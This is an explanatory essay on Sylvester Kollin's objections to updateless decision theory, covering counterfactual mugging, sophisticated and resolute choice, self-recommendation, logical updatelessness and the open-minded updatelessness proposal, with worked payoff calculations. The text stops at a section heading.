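# Sylvester Kollin on the problems of updateless decision theory

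## What is updateless decision theory, and what has Kollin written about it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 on LessWrong, the web forum where most of the argument about it has since taken place. An agent that follows UDT works out which plan looked best before it had learned anything, and sticks to that plan even when its later information favours a different act. Sylvester Kollin, a philosopher who posts on the same forum, has questioned several of the reasons people give for choosing this way, and has also helped write a revised version of the theory.

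### Counterfactual mugging

The puzzle that best shows the idea's appeal is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong in 2009. An honest and extremely accurate predictor of people's behavior tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for $100. On heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it foresaw that you would have paid the $100 on tails. You know all this, and the coin has landed tails. Do you pay?

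Before the toss, being the sort of person who pays is a very good bet:

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

Someone who would refuse gets nothing however the coin lands, so refusing is worth zero. But once the coin has landed, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, because the $10,000 was available only if the coin had landed the other way.

The argument for paying doesn't require an infallible predictor. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, a payer can expect 5,000*q* − 50 dollars and a refuser 5,000(1 − *q*), so paying has the higher expected value when *q* is above 0.505. The calculations made before and after the toss are both correct. The first uses a probability of one half for heads and the second uses zero, and the dispute is over which probability an agent should use when choosing.

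### The updateless rule

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes account of its observations. A *policy* is a full plan, with an act for every observation the agent might make. In counterfactual mugging only the request for $100 calls for a decision, so there are just two policies, paying and refusing. An *updateful* agent revises its probabilities as it observes things and chooses each act by the revised ones. An *updateless* agent picks the policy that is best by its prior and keeps to it whatever it later observes. In symbols, it follows the policy

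$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_{o \in O} P(o\,;\pi)\, U(o)$$

Here Π is the set of available policies and π is any one of them. *O* is the set of possible outcomes, and *U*(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*, which measures how much the agent wants it. *P*(*o*; π) is the prior probability of *o* on the supposition that the agent follows π. The sum is the expected utility of π, and π* is the policy that maximizes it. The semicolon is deliberately vague because people disagree about what "on the supposition that" should mean. An updateful agent calculates a similar sum for each single act, using the probabilities it holds after its observations. After seeing tails, it compares −100 with 0 and refuses.

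It would be easy to conclude that an updateless agent ignores evidence, but that is wrong. "Take an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and a good one by almost any prior. In everyday cases updateless and updateful agents behave alike, and a little algebra explains why. Group the outcomes by the observation *e* that comes before them, and write π(*e*) for the act that the policy prescribes on observing *e*. The value of the policy is then

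$$V(\pi) = \sum_{e} P(e) \sum_{o} P(o \mid e\,;\pi(e))\, U(o)$$

If the act prescribed for one observation doesn't affect what happens after any other observation, or how likely the observations are, the agent can maximise each inner sum separately, which is what an updateful agent does. Counterfactual mugging violates this condition because what you receive on heads depends on what your policy prescribes on tails. The agent can then no longer maximise each sum separately, and a loss in one branch can lead to a gain in the other.

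The drawback is that a UDT agent always relies on its original prior, even if that prior is badly wrong. An agent whose prior gave far too much weight to heads would keep paying for the sake of the heads outcome. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that the decision theorist Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, includes the warning that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

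### Garrabrant's three distinctions

Updatelessness gives UDT its name, but the theory has other parts, and a good deal of confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. A 2021 conversation that Rob Bensinger published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* helps to separate them. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and OP is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. In the conversation, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant pictured decision theories as the cells of a 2×2×2 cube, with two options along each dimension.

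One choice is between conditional probabilities and counterfactuals. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it is evidence for, and causal decision theory (CDT) by what it would cause. The two theories recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent can take both a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, or take only the opaque box. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take it alone. For an EDT agent, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent takes both, reasoning that its choice can't change what is in the opaque box and that taking both yields an extra $1,000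 either way.

EDT and CDT may diverge less often than the textbook cases suggest. The usual example in CDT's favour is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard account, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. Demski thinks that EDT and CDT agents would do the same thing here. The usual argument for that view is the "tickle defence", which holds that an agent that notices its own craving already has this evidence, so smoking adds nothing to it.

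Another choice is whether to update. Garrabrant thought the general view around MIRI and LessWrong was that one should not. Demski was more hesitant, and considered it reasonable to believe, as Demski had at times, that updatelessness is "doomed" and that theorists must find some other route to paying in counterfactual mugging. Demski also asked which prior the agent should use, and whether realistic agents have one at all, which the formula above does not address.

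The remaining choice is whether the agent sees itself as a physical object or as an algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the algorithmic view with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. An agent that sees itself as an algorithm considers what would happen if the algorithm gave each possible output everywhere it runs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is in effect another place where the algorithm runs, so the agent can reason in a broadly causal style and still take only the opaque box.

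Demski wanted to split this last dimension further. Someone may understand that they control all the running copies of their algorithm and still think in terms of single acts rather than policies. They get Newcomb's problem right but get it wrong when both boxes are transparent. They can see the million dollars, and it is hard to keep in mind that the predictor was responding to what they would do on seeing it.

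The theories can be classified by the three choices as follows. Timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's earlier proposal from 2010, is included for comparison.

| Theory | Conditional probabilities or counterfactuals | Updating | The agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | counterfactuals | updateful | a physical object |
| EDT | conditional probabilities | updateful | a physical object |
| TDT | counterfactuals | updateful | an algorithm |
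| UDT | open; Dai leans towards conditional probabilities | updateless | an algorithm |
| FDT | counterfactuals in the 2017 paper | updateless, though Demski treats this as optional | an algorithm |
| UCDT | counterfactuals | updateless | an algorithm |
| UEDT | conditional probabilities | updateless | an algorithm |

According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares meant functional decision theory (FDT), the subject of their paper, to cover any updateless, algorithmic theory and to stay neutral between counterfactuals and conditional probabilities. He says they wrote it up with counterfactuals because philosophers would find that easier to follow. Dai disliked this emphasis. Soares recalled that Dai wanted ordinary conditioning, applied to a probability distribution that covers unproved statements of logic as well as facts about the world, and that this was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

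The name "UDT" leaves open how to read the semicolon in the formula, so Kollin introduced two more specific names in September 2022, in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*. Updateless evidential decision theory (UEDT) reads *P*(*o*; π) as the ordinary conditional probability *P*(*o* | π), the probability of the outcome given that the agent's algorithm yields π. Updateless causal decision theory (UCDT) reads it as a logical counterfactual, which sets the algorithm's output to π, as if by intervening on it, and counts only what lies downstream of that output. Kollin takes UCDT to be the standard formulation. The two theories are supposed to give different answers in Troll Bridge, a logical relative of the smoking lesion, where the received view is that UCDT gets the right answer. Kollin was not sure what to conclude from Troll Bridge, and prefers UEDT because of how the two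 theories handle a Prisoner's Dilemma between agents who are similar but not identical.

Counterfactual mugging tests only one of the three choices. During the MIRI conversation, Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, asked for a case that separates an agent that updates but evaluates whole policies from one that does not update at all. Demski offered counterfactual mugging. An agent that thinks of itself as an algorithm and compares complete policies will still refuse to pay if it has first updated on tails, because it then assigns probability zero to the branch in which paying earns anything. This is why TDT fails the test. An agent can also be updateless without thinking of itself as an algorithm. Kollin, commenting on LessWrong as SMK, has pointed out that the philosopher Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" of 2010 amounts to updateless CDT in its causal version and updateless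 EDT in its evidential one. An argument against updatelessness therefore applies well beyond UDT, but an argument about logical counterfactuals may not affect updatelessness.

### Kollin's work

Kollin is a doctoral student in practical philosophy at Stockholm University. According to Kollin's profile page, *Sylvester Kollin*, the dissertation is about decision-making under severe uncertainty and unawareness, which means not having thought of some of the possibilities. The posts on updatelessness grew out of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems and with risks of suffering on an enormous scale, where Kollin was a summer fellow in 2022. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) mentions two posts on decision theory from the fellowship. The first, published on 15 September, was the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma post, and the second,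 published on 29 September, was about whether FDT and the older theories are comparable at all. The third main text, *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023) by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, considers what an agent committed to a policy should do when it becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed its original choice. The rest of Kollin's case is in comment threads, especially exchanges with Dai and with Martín Soto, a researcher who had worked with Demski on updatelessness.

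The post of 29 September bears directly on Garrabrant's cube. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT largely by showing that its followers end up richer than followers of CDT or EDT. Kollin objected that these theories also differ on what an agent is, so their followers are not really facing the same decision problem. Kollin invented a "genetic decision theory", on which anyone who shares your genes is you. Judged by its own standards, this theory does very well when identical twins play a Prisoner's Dilemma, but nobody would take that as a reason to believe that a person is a set of genes. One commenter replied that the genetic view is false, since twins sometimes choose differently, and that anyone can check this. Kollin agreed and thought this supported the objection, because people should argue about what an agent is on grounds such as accuracy, not winnings. If both theories use the same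 view of what an agent is, FDT differs from CDT only in being updateless.

Kollin had seen no good case for thinking it rational to pay the $100, and told Dai so. Dai was less committed to UDT than Kollin had supposed, calling it a "relatively promising direction to explore", not a finished theory. Dai was unsure about personally paying, but more confident that people should build AIs that pay. Kollin had no answer on that last point, and suggested that much of the forum's debate had mixed up separate questions. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Kollin separated the normative question of whether updatelessness is rationally compelling from the constructive question of whether to build updateless AIs, and both from the descriptive question of whether some agents, including advanced AIs, will in fact commit to being updateless. Because these questions are separate,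 someone could consistently refuse to pay the $100 and still want to build an AI that pays, and Kollin expects the three answers to differ.

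## Does consistency over time require updatelessness?

The usual argument for updatelessness starts from a problem with CDT and EDT. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, agents who follow either theory want to bind themselves to pay, because paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero. If they can't bind themselves and the coin lands tails, they keep their $100. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, called this "dynamic instability", since the agent before the toss and the agent after it seem to work against each other. An updateless agent pays without having to bind itself first.

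Kollin replied that this isn't quite right if "instability" means dynamic inconsistency, which is adopting a plan and later failing to carry it out. An agent that follows sophisticated choice, the standard philosophical theory of choice over time, refuses to pay the mugger and is still dynamically consistent.

### Sophisticated choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the idea with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. A *naive* Ulysses assumes he can follow any plan he likes, so he sails to the island unrestrained and stays there once he hears the song. A *sophisticated* Ulysses predicts that he would stay, so he rules out listening freely and sailing on, and has the crew tie him to the mast. A *resolute* chooser picks the plan that looks best at the outset and sticks to it.

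In the mugging, the sophisticated chooser starts with the last decision. It predicts that if the coin lands tails, it will compare −100 with 0 and refuse to pay. It therefore can't carry out the plan to pay on tails, however good that plan looks now. The only plan left is to refuse, so it does. With a perfect predictor, the results are as follows.

| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Act after tails | Keeps to its plan? | Expected winnings |
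|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | pay | refuse | no | $0 |
| Sophisticated | refuse | refuse | yes | $0 |
| Sophisticated, with a way to bind itself | bind itself to pay | pay | yes | $4,950 minus the cost of binding |
| Resolute or updateless | pay | pay | yes | $4,950 |

Kollin is right that dynamic consistency doesn't require paying. But consistency doesn't make the sophisticated chooser any richer than the naive one, and the sophisticated chooser knows this. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, the sophisticated chooser would spend up to 10,000*q* − 5,050 dollars before the toss on a device that forced it to pay, which is $3,950 if the predictor is right 90% of the time.

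A sophisticated chooser can fail stronger notions of consistency. The economist Peter Hammond required that an agent be able to plan on whichever path looks best at the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammond showed that only a fully Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected utility and updates in the standard way, can always do this. But in the mugging even a fully Bayesian chooser can't plan on that path, because the mugging, unlike an ordinary decision tree, includes a predictor who rewards you in one branch for what you would do in another.

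The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz examines a related principle, that if a plan is rational to choose, it should also be rational to carry out. He describes a case in which some forms of CDT violate this principle. Schwarz considers only cases where the agent learns nothing relevant between the choices, so the principle could hold in those cases and still leave open what to do after a coin toss.

### Soto's and Dai's replies

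Soto answered that "stability" had meant not needing commitments. A decision theory is stable in this sense if it always recommends the same actions as its resolute version. Kollin called this "a bit question-begging" and asked whether instability, defined this way, is a problem at all.

The complaint seems fair. In the mugging, the resolute version of CDT or EDT pays, so Soto's definition counts a theory as stable only if its followers already act as an updateless agent would. Someone who thinks refusing is rational has no reason to be bothered by failing the test. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, makes the same objection about the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Taking one box is the policy that makes the most money in expectation only under a prior that leaves the boxes' contents uncertain, and by the time you choose, you know what they contain. DiGiovanni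 would attribute any fault to your earlier self's inability to bind your later one.

Dai's version is harder to dismiss because it uses only the chooser's own standards, so it doesn't beg the question as Soto's definition does. Dai pointed out that "wants to commit" is ambiguous. A sophisticated chooser arguably wants to commit to paying, and arguably doesn't, because it knows that a mere resolution would be futile. Dai therefore proposed asking whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep the one it has. A sophisticated chooser wouldn't, because before the toss it would turn itself into an agent that pays. Kollin conceded that sophistication seems as if it "might be self-undermining", but added that this wasn't clear and might depend on how one interprets sophisticated and resolute choice.

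### Self-recommendation

Philosophers had already studied something close to Dai's test. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem, so you can apply the rule to it. Richard Pettigrew calls a theory *self-recommending* if it is one of the options it permits when you use it to choose a decision theory. Kollin was thinking of extending Pettigrew's 2023 work to choice over time.

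Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a more exact definition. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face, and a perspective is a set of probabilities and utilities. Let *S* be the set of strategies that a follower of rule *X* might actually carry out, and *B*(*p*) the set that *X* ranks best from perspective *p*. The rule is self-recommending from *p* when

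$$S_X \subseteq B_X(p)$$

No rule passes from every perspective, and some failures don't count against a rule. For example, if you know that you will forget how a coin landed before you can bet on it, you would rather always bet on the right side than follow EDT with a faulty memory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update properly, keep the same values and follow their rule.

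EDT and CDT still fail. An EDT agent facing two transparent boxes takes both and so usually gets only $1,000, even though EDT itself implies that it would have been better to be someone who takes one. CDT fails in a case with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, ever faster, so that he has offered them all after two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her and each piece is worth its share, but she loses 10 units if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she had stopped after 100 pieces, she would have ended up with almost 1.

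Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who devised the apple case, blame Eve's failure on her inability to bind herself, and DiGiovanni says much the same about the boxes. Meacham calls their view the Binding Principle, which says that if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. By that principle, such failures don't count against EDT or CDT, because agents who can bind themselves do as well as possible by the standards of their own theory. Meacham rejects the principle, comparing it to a similar and equally problematic one about acts that involve randomizing. Whether such failures are a problem for Kollin's sophisticated chooser depends largely on who is right about the principle.

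Even if Meacham is right, Dai's test doesn't lead all the way to UDT. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the prediction before you were born. As Meacham notes, a CDT agent that can bind itself will still take both boxes, because nothing it does now can cause a different prediction. A CDT agent that rewrites itself today has a causal reason to become updateless about what it learns from now on, but not about predictions already made.

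The test also concerns what to adopt beforehand. DiGiovanni accepts that it might be reasonable before the event to convince yourself that updatelessness is rational, but denies that your later self has reason to act on it. Kollin separates three questions: whether updatelessness is rational, whether we should build it into AIs, and whether AIs will adopt it. Someone designing an AI, or an AI deciding whether to rewrite itself, is in the position of the agent before the toss, while the person asked for $100 is deciding after it. Self-recommendation is therefore a much better argument for building updateless AIs, or for expecting AIs to become updateless, than for paying the $100.

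### Paying without being updateless

An updateful agent might also have a reason to pay. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates you and tells the simulation that it landed tails. When someone asks you for $100, you can't tell whether you are the real person on tails or the simulation on heads. If you give each possibility a probability of one half, and the simulated you cares about the real person's money, the expected value of paying is $4,950, just as it was before the toss. On those assumptions, a CDT agent can reach that figure while using all its information. If this always worked, updateful and updateless agents would make the same choices.

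The simulation argument can explain paying in particular cases, but it is no general substitute for updatelessness. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that in some problems, no theory of self-locating belief (belief about which of several people or moments you are) within the class the paper defines leads a CDT agent to the policy that was uniquely best beforehand. Loosening the conditions on these theories doesn't help. For any theory in a more general class, there are problems in which a CDT agent may adopt any policy that gives every act some chance, even though some of these policies are worse than others in advance.

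### Resolute choice, cohesive decision theory and UDT

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book, long before UDT. Kollin thought it unclear how far updatelessness differs from resolute choice, but answered that resolute choice is much more permissive. On Kollin's reading, it requires only that you prefer the same plan whether you face the choices one at a time or all at once, and that your favourite plan doesn't change along the way. Neither condition requires you to maximize expected utility according to your prior.

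The Allais paradox shows the difference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a lottery has 100 tickets. Many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing either way, the same people prefer $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 over $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. No way of assigning utilities to sums of money makes both preferences maximize expected utility.

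Now suppose these people learn that their ticket is between 1 and 34 before they choose. Both cases then offer the same choice, between a certain $2,400 and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. A resolute chooser can take the safe option in one case and the gamble in the other, because that was the plan. An updateless agent that values only money would never have formed both plans.

The main objection to resolute choice is that it seems to require people to act against their own preferences. If you value keeping your word, your preferences should already reflect that when the time comes, and if you don't, it is hard to see why you should follow an old plan. For Bermúdez (2010), the problem is that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective, but you have to act from another. Kollin's impression was that most philosophers think resolute choice is irrational, or even senseless, if it is meant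 as a rule for choosing by preference.

A defender of UDT can answer that updateless agents don't override their preferences, because those preferences are over whole policies. Yudkowsky took this position in the comments on Soto's post, denying that rational choice ever meant doing what is best in the one branch where you find yourself. The position is coherent, but someone in the tails branch with $100 may reasonably ask for an argument for it.

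Meacham's cohesive decision theory is much closer to updatelessness than resolute choice is, and Dai agreed that it appears equivalent to updateless CDT or EDT. It attracted little attention. Meacham used it mainly to rebut the claim that every decision rule leads to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves, and, as Kollin noted, discussed its independent interest only in a footnote. Kollin thought that combining it with Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 version of CDT would give roughly updateless CDT.

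Dai replied that the parts of UDT had precedents but that, as far as Dai knew, nobody in academic philosophy had combined updatelessness with the view of the agent as an algorithm before MIRI researchers did. Dai found it odd that so few philosophers saw this as a promising direction. Kollin thought that philosophers had little reason to engage with an unpublished and imprecise proposal when they already had similar ideas of their own, and asked what was so special about this combination. Dai said that it had solved, or had seemed a good step towards solving, many of the problems Dai was interested in at the time. Dai seems to be right that MIRI researchers were the first to combine the two ideas, but that doesn't make the combination correct, and Dai didn't say it did.

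### Dai's doubts and self-regarding values

According to Dai, people on LessWrong were at first excited that UDT seemed to solve several problems at once, but then kept finding new ones with no clear fix. Dai has written about being unsure whether UDT is "even on the right track". Kollin was not convinced that all seven open problems on Dai's list were real. Kollin didn't understand some of them, and others seemed misconceived or seemed to have obvious answers, though Kollin admitted to not having read all the posts behind them.

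The first problem on the list concerns *indexical* values, those that refer to oneself, here and now. Suppose someone is about to copy you. One copy will wake in a red room and the other in a blue room. Beforehand you care about both equally, so you would welcome a deal that costs the red copy $100 and gives the blue copy $10,000. Then you wake in the red room. If you want money for *yourself*, you no longer like the deal, although you have learned only where you are.

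An agent with such values would rewrite them before the copying if it could. UDT avoids the conflict by assuming a utility function that ranks whole outcomes and can't refer to "me". The function can give the two copies different weights, but those weights can't change when the agent wakes up in the red room. Dai thinks that people seem to have indexical values and doesn't know whether they should. For AIs, Dai considers such values probably irrelevant or undesirable. This fits with Dai being more confident that AIs should pay the mugger than that people should.

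### A mugging decided by a digit of pi

So far the agent has had to disregard only how a coin landed, but a digit of pi can replace the coin. You name a position far along in the expansion before you know what game you are playing, so the predictor can't have picked a convenient one. If the digit there is even, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is odd, you get $10,000, provided the predictor foresaw that you would have paid had it been even. Before calculating the digit, you give each possibility a probability of one half, so the policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950. You then calculate the digit and find that it is even.

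The arguments from stability apply here as they did to the coin. Before calculating, you would want to bind yourself to pay, or rewrite yourself as someone who pays. An agent that is updateless about coins but updateful about arithmetic is therefore unstable in Soto's sense. If instability is a fault, the agent needs *logical* updatelessness too: it must choose as if it had not yet learned certain results of logic or calculation.

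An updateless agent can still do mathematics. Yudkowsky stressed, and Soto agreed, that it never has to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. It can work out the digit, use it to win a quiz about pi, and still pay the mugger. But someone has to decide in advance which acts should depend on which results, and that requires a prior over mathematical facts.

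Such a prior is hard to define. In standard probability theory every logical truth has probability one, so the prior gives probability one to the digit being even and zero to its being odd. Soto and Demski tried using logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved statements and improve them as they compute. But these probabilities keep changing, so one has to choose a stage to serve as the prior. An early stage includes too little mathematics to judge policies sensibly, while a late one may already have settled whether the digit is even. Soto concluded that the framework leaves what to update on as a free parameter. Demski likewise says that one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT is which mathematical truths a prior should include.

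In a 2023 draft report, Soto described a further problem with the predictor's side of the game. With a coin, the predictor can run your algorithm with the observation "tails" and see what you do. This creates no contradiction, because the coin could have landed that way. But suppose the digit is odd and the predictor wants to know what you would do if it were even. A simulated you could calculate the digit and notice that something is wrong. To prevent this, the predictor would have to alter the part of your thinking that works out the digit, and Soto knew of no principled way to identify that part.

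One commenter on Soto's post proposed that an agent should update on its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It loses money in muggings like this one, but the commenter expected them to be rare and was willing to accept the losses. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, and that other agents would respect it.

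The commenter's compromise is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the argument from stability. If an agent may sometimes want to bind itself and still be rational when it doesn't follow through, a sophisticated chooser can say the same about the coin. Soto thinks that only a completely updateless agent would have no use for commitments, and that complete updatelessness is bad. The joint post by Macé, Clifton and Kollin leaves the problem of logical updatelessness open.

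### Choosing acts and choosing policies

The two sides may be answering different questions. If CDT and EDT are about which act is best now, and UDT is about which policy is best to have, then they don't conflict. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes Yudkowsky and Soares as measuring the rationality of a *pattern* of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doesn't find it compelling to judge a decision by how the agent fares in possible worlds that she isn't in. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the academic indifference to these theories comes from a semantic disagreement about what the project of decision theory is. Kollin's earlier claim that FDT can't be compared directly with CDT and EDT is similar,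 though it rests on what an agent is.

Demski argued against this peace settlement in a 2026 essay. A decision problem is usually taken to consist of an agent's beliefs and values at one moment and the acts then available. Demski thinks this leaves out whether the agent could ever be in that position. In the smoking lesion problem, CDT agents smoke. A CDT agent who knows this about itself can't also believe that, for agents like itself, smoking is a sign of the lesion. So in the problem as stated, the agent has false beliefs and is judged by how it acts on them.

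Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a process that can take any decision procedure as input. The process can consult the procedure several times, in different situations, and returns a result with a utility. In the mugging, it consults the procedure for real if the coin lands tails, and hypothetically if it lands heads, when the predictor asks what the agent would do. A procedure that pays gains $4,950 on average, and one that refuses gains nothing. A problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when that procedure is used.

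How much this favours UDT depends on what has to match. Under Demski's looser condition, a predictor may imagine you seeing something that never happens, and UDT does best. Under a stricter condition, an agent the predictor imagines must know that it might be imaginary, as in the simulation argument above, and updateful agents do better. Demski leans towards the looser condition because it covers more cases, but takes both seriously.

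The essay makes a good case that a single moment of choice is too small a unit for comparing decision theories, but it is less convincing against someone who refuses to pay. Its verdict for UDT depends on judging procedures by their average results over both ways the coin could land, and the refuser objects that one of those ways is no longer possible. Demski also argues that the parts of an agent shouldn't work against each other, but allows that an agent may care only about the real world, whichever that turns out to be. Such an agent can refuse to pay without any conflict between its parts.

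Demski acknowledges that UDT has a disadvantage too. CDT and EDT agents need only their current beliefs and values (and, for CDT, some causal information), while a UDT agent also needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. This requirement is easy to meet if the agent has had a suitable prior all along, but hard if it later comes to think in terms that its prior didn't cover. Demski suggests that the agent might then have to carry a revisable prior alongside its current beliefs.

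## What should a committed agent do when it discovers a possibility it had missed?

In their joint post, Macé and colleagues worried that advanced AI systems might commit themselves early, while their priors still leave out important possibilities. For example, an AI could settle on a bargaining strategy without having conceived of the other side's notion of fairness, then discover that notion halfway through the negotiation.

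### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explained why a capable AI might make commitments before it has thought things through. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. But this works only for whoever does it first, and if both do it they crash. An agent that chooses purely by expected consequences therefore has a reason to commit as soon as possible, which conflicts with its reason to keep learning.

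An agent known to be updateless has the same advantage as the driver without a steering wheel, because others know that it will stick to its policy. Macé and colleagues inferred that commitment races may push AIs to become updateless as early as they can. An AI that does so earlier is likely to have overlooked more possibilities.

### Why ordinary updating can't fix the prior

Standard updating, or conditionalization, can't repair an omission of this kind. Kollin, commenting as SMK, gave a short example. An agent has thought of only two possibilities, *X* and *Y*, and is certain that one of them is true. Whatever evidence *E* it then receives, provided *E* had some probability to begin with,

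$$P(X \lor Y \mid E) = 1$$

An agent that is certain of *X* or *Y* may later think of a third possibility, *Z*, which is incompatible with both. Conditionalization requires the agent to stay certain of *X* or *Y*, so *Z* must have probability zero. Awareness growth differs from learning because it requires a new prior, defined over a larger set of possibilities.

A popular proposal among philosophers and economists for setting the new prior is *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. If an agent gave 0.6 to *X* and 0.4 to *Y*, and now gives 0.2 to *Z*, then *X* gets 0.48 and *Y* gets 0.32. The proposal doesn't determine how much *Z* should get. Macé and colleagues also cite an objection from Mahtani and from Steele and Stefánsson, that becoming aware of *Z* can itself be evidence about *X* and *Y*. For instance, if *Z* would make sense only in a world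 where *Y* was rare, then thinking of *Z* might reasonably change the ratio of *X* to *Y*.

### Alice and the crazy predictor

The post considers a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. Alice sees whether the predictor dared or swerved, then makes her own choice. Her best payoff is 0, which she gets if she dares and the predictor swerves. She gets −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

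A *normal* predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and responds in whatever way is best for itself. If she would swerve when it dares, it dares. If she would dare regardless, it swerves. A *crazy* predictor dares no matter what. Let *p* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Always daring gets Alice 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so

$$U(\text{always dare}) = -10p, \qquad U(\text{swerve if the predictor dares}) = -1$$

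She should be ready to swerve if *p* is greater than 1/10. With *p* = 0.2, the figures are as follows.

| If the predictor dares, Alice will | Result against a normal predictor (80%) | Result against a crazy predictor (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to always daring and expects every predictor to swerve. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that a predictor might be crazy.

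If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores the new possibility and dares. This is dynamically consistent, but Macé and colleagues think it is clearly undesirable when the prior left out something important. It can also leave an agent without instructions. An agent who discovers that the game's rules forbid her planned move needs another principle, such as following the nearest policy that the rules allow.

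If she is *open-minded*, she works out what prior she now thinks she should have had at the start, had she been aware of everything she can now conceive of. She then follows the best policy by that prior, among those consistent with what she has already done, which means swerving when *p* = 0.2.

This is still a form of updatelessness, because the open-minded Alice revises her prior when she thinks of something new but doesn't update it on having seen the predictor dare. Suppose she decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of only 0.05. Always daring is then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she dares. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so Alice can work out that the predictor in front of her is crazy, and she crashes anyway. An updateful Alice would swerve, whatever *p* was.

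### Exploitation

A normal predictor can take advantage of this. With *p* = 0.2, it foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and then swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making the agent aware of new possibilities, and the agent's revised policy then does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have.

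They define two kinds of open-mindedness in response. An agent with *ex-ante optimal* open-mindedness always follows the policy that is best by its revised prior, as Alice does when she swerves. An agent with *unexploitable* open-mindedness does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable. In that case it keeps to a policy it accepted before its awareness grew, so an Alice of this kind dares.

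No rule can always protect an agent from exploitation and also maximize expected utility by its revised prior, as the game shows. Once the predictor has dared and Alice has thought of the crazy type, she can only dare or swerve. Swerving has the higher expected utility by her revised prior (−1 against −2), but it lets the normal predictor exploit her, which daring would prevent. The same conflict arises whenever an agent's change of mind after a discovery hurts it against those who engineer the discovery but helps it on average over everyone it might have faced.

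Alice could do better against some predictors by randomizing, but the post considers only policies that fix her act. Suppose a normal predictor has the same payoffs as Alice and can foresee her odds but not how her dice will land. If she dares slightly more than a tenth of the time when the predictor dares, the predictor does better to swerve. She then gets 0 against a normal predictor and about −1.9 against a crazy one, or −0.38 overall, which is better than either row of the table. This doesn't work against a predictor that can also foresee the dice, as a perfect predictor presumably can.

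Macé and colleagues prefer the first kind of open-mindedness, and think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If an agent endorses its revised prior and won't accept a policy that is worse by that prior, it has to accept being exploited sometimes. This seems right as far as it goes. Alice loses 0.8 on average to normal predictors but gains 1.8 by avoiding crashes with crazy ones, so she would be worse off if she refused to swerve just to avoid being exploited.

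### Objections to the joint post

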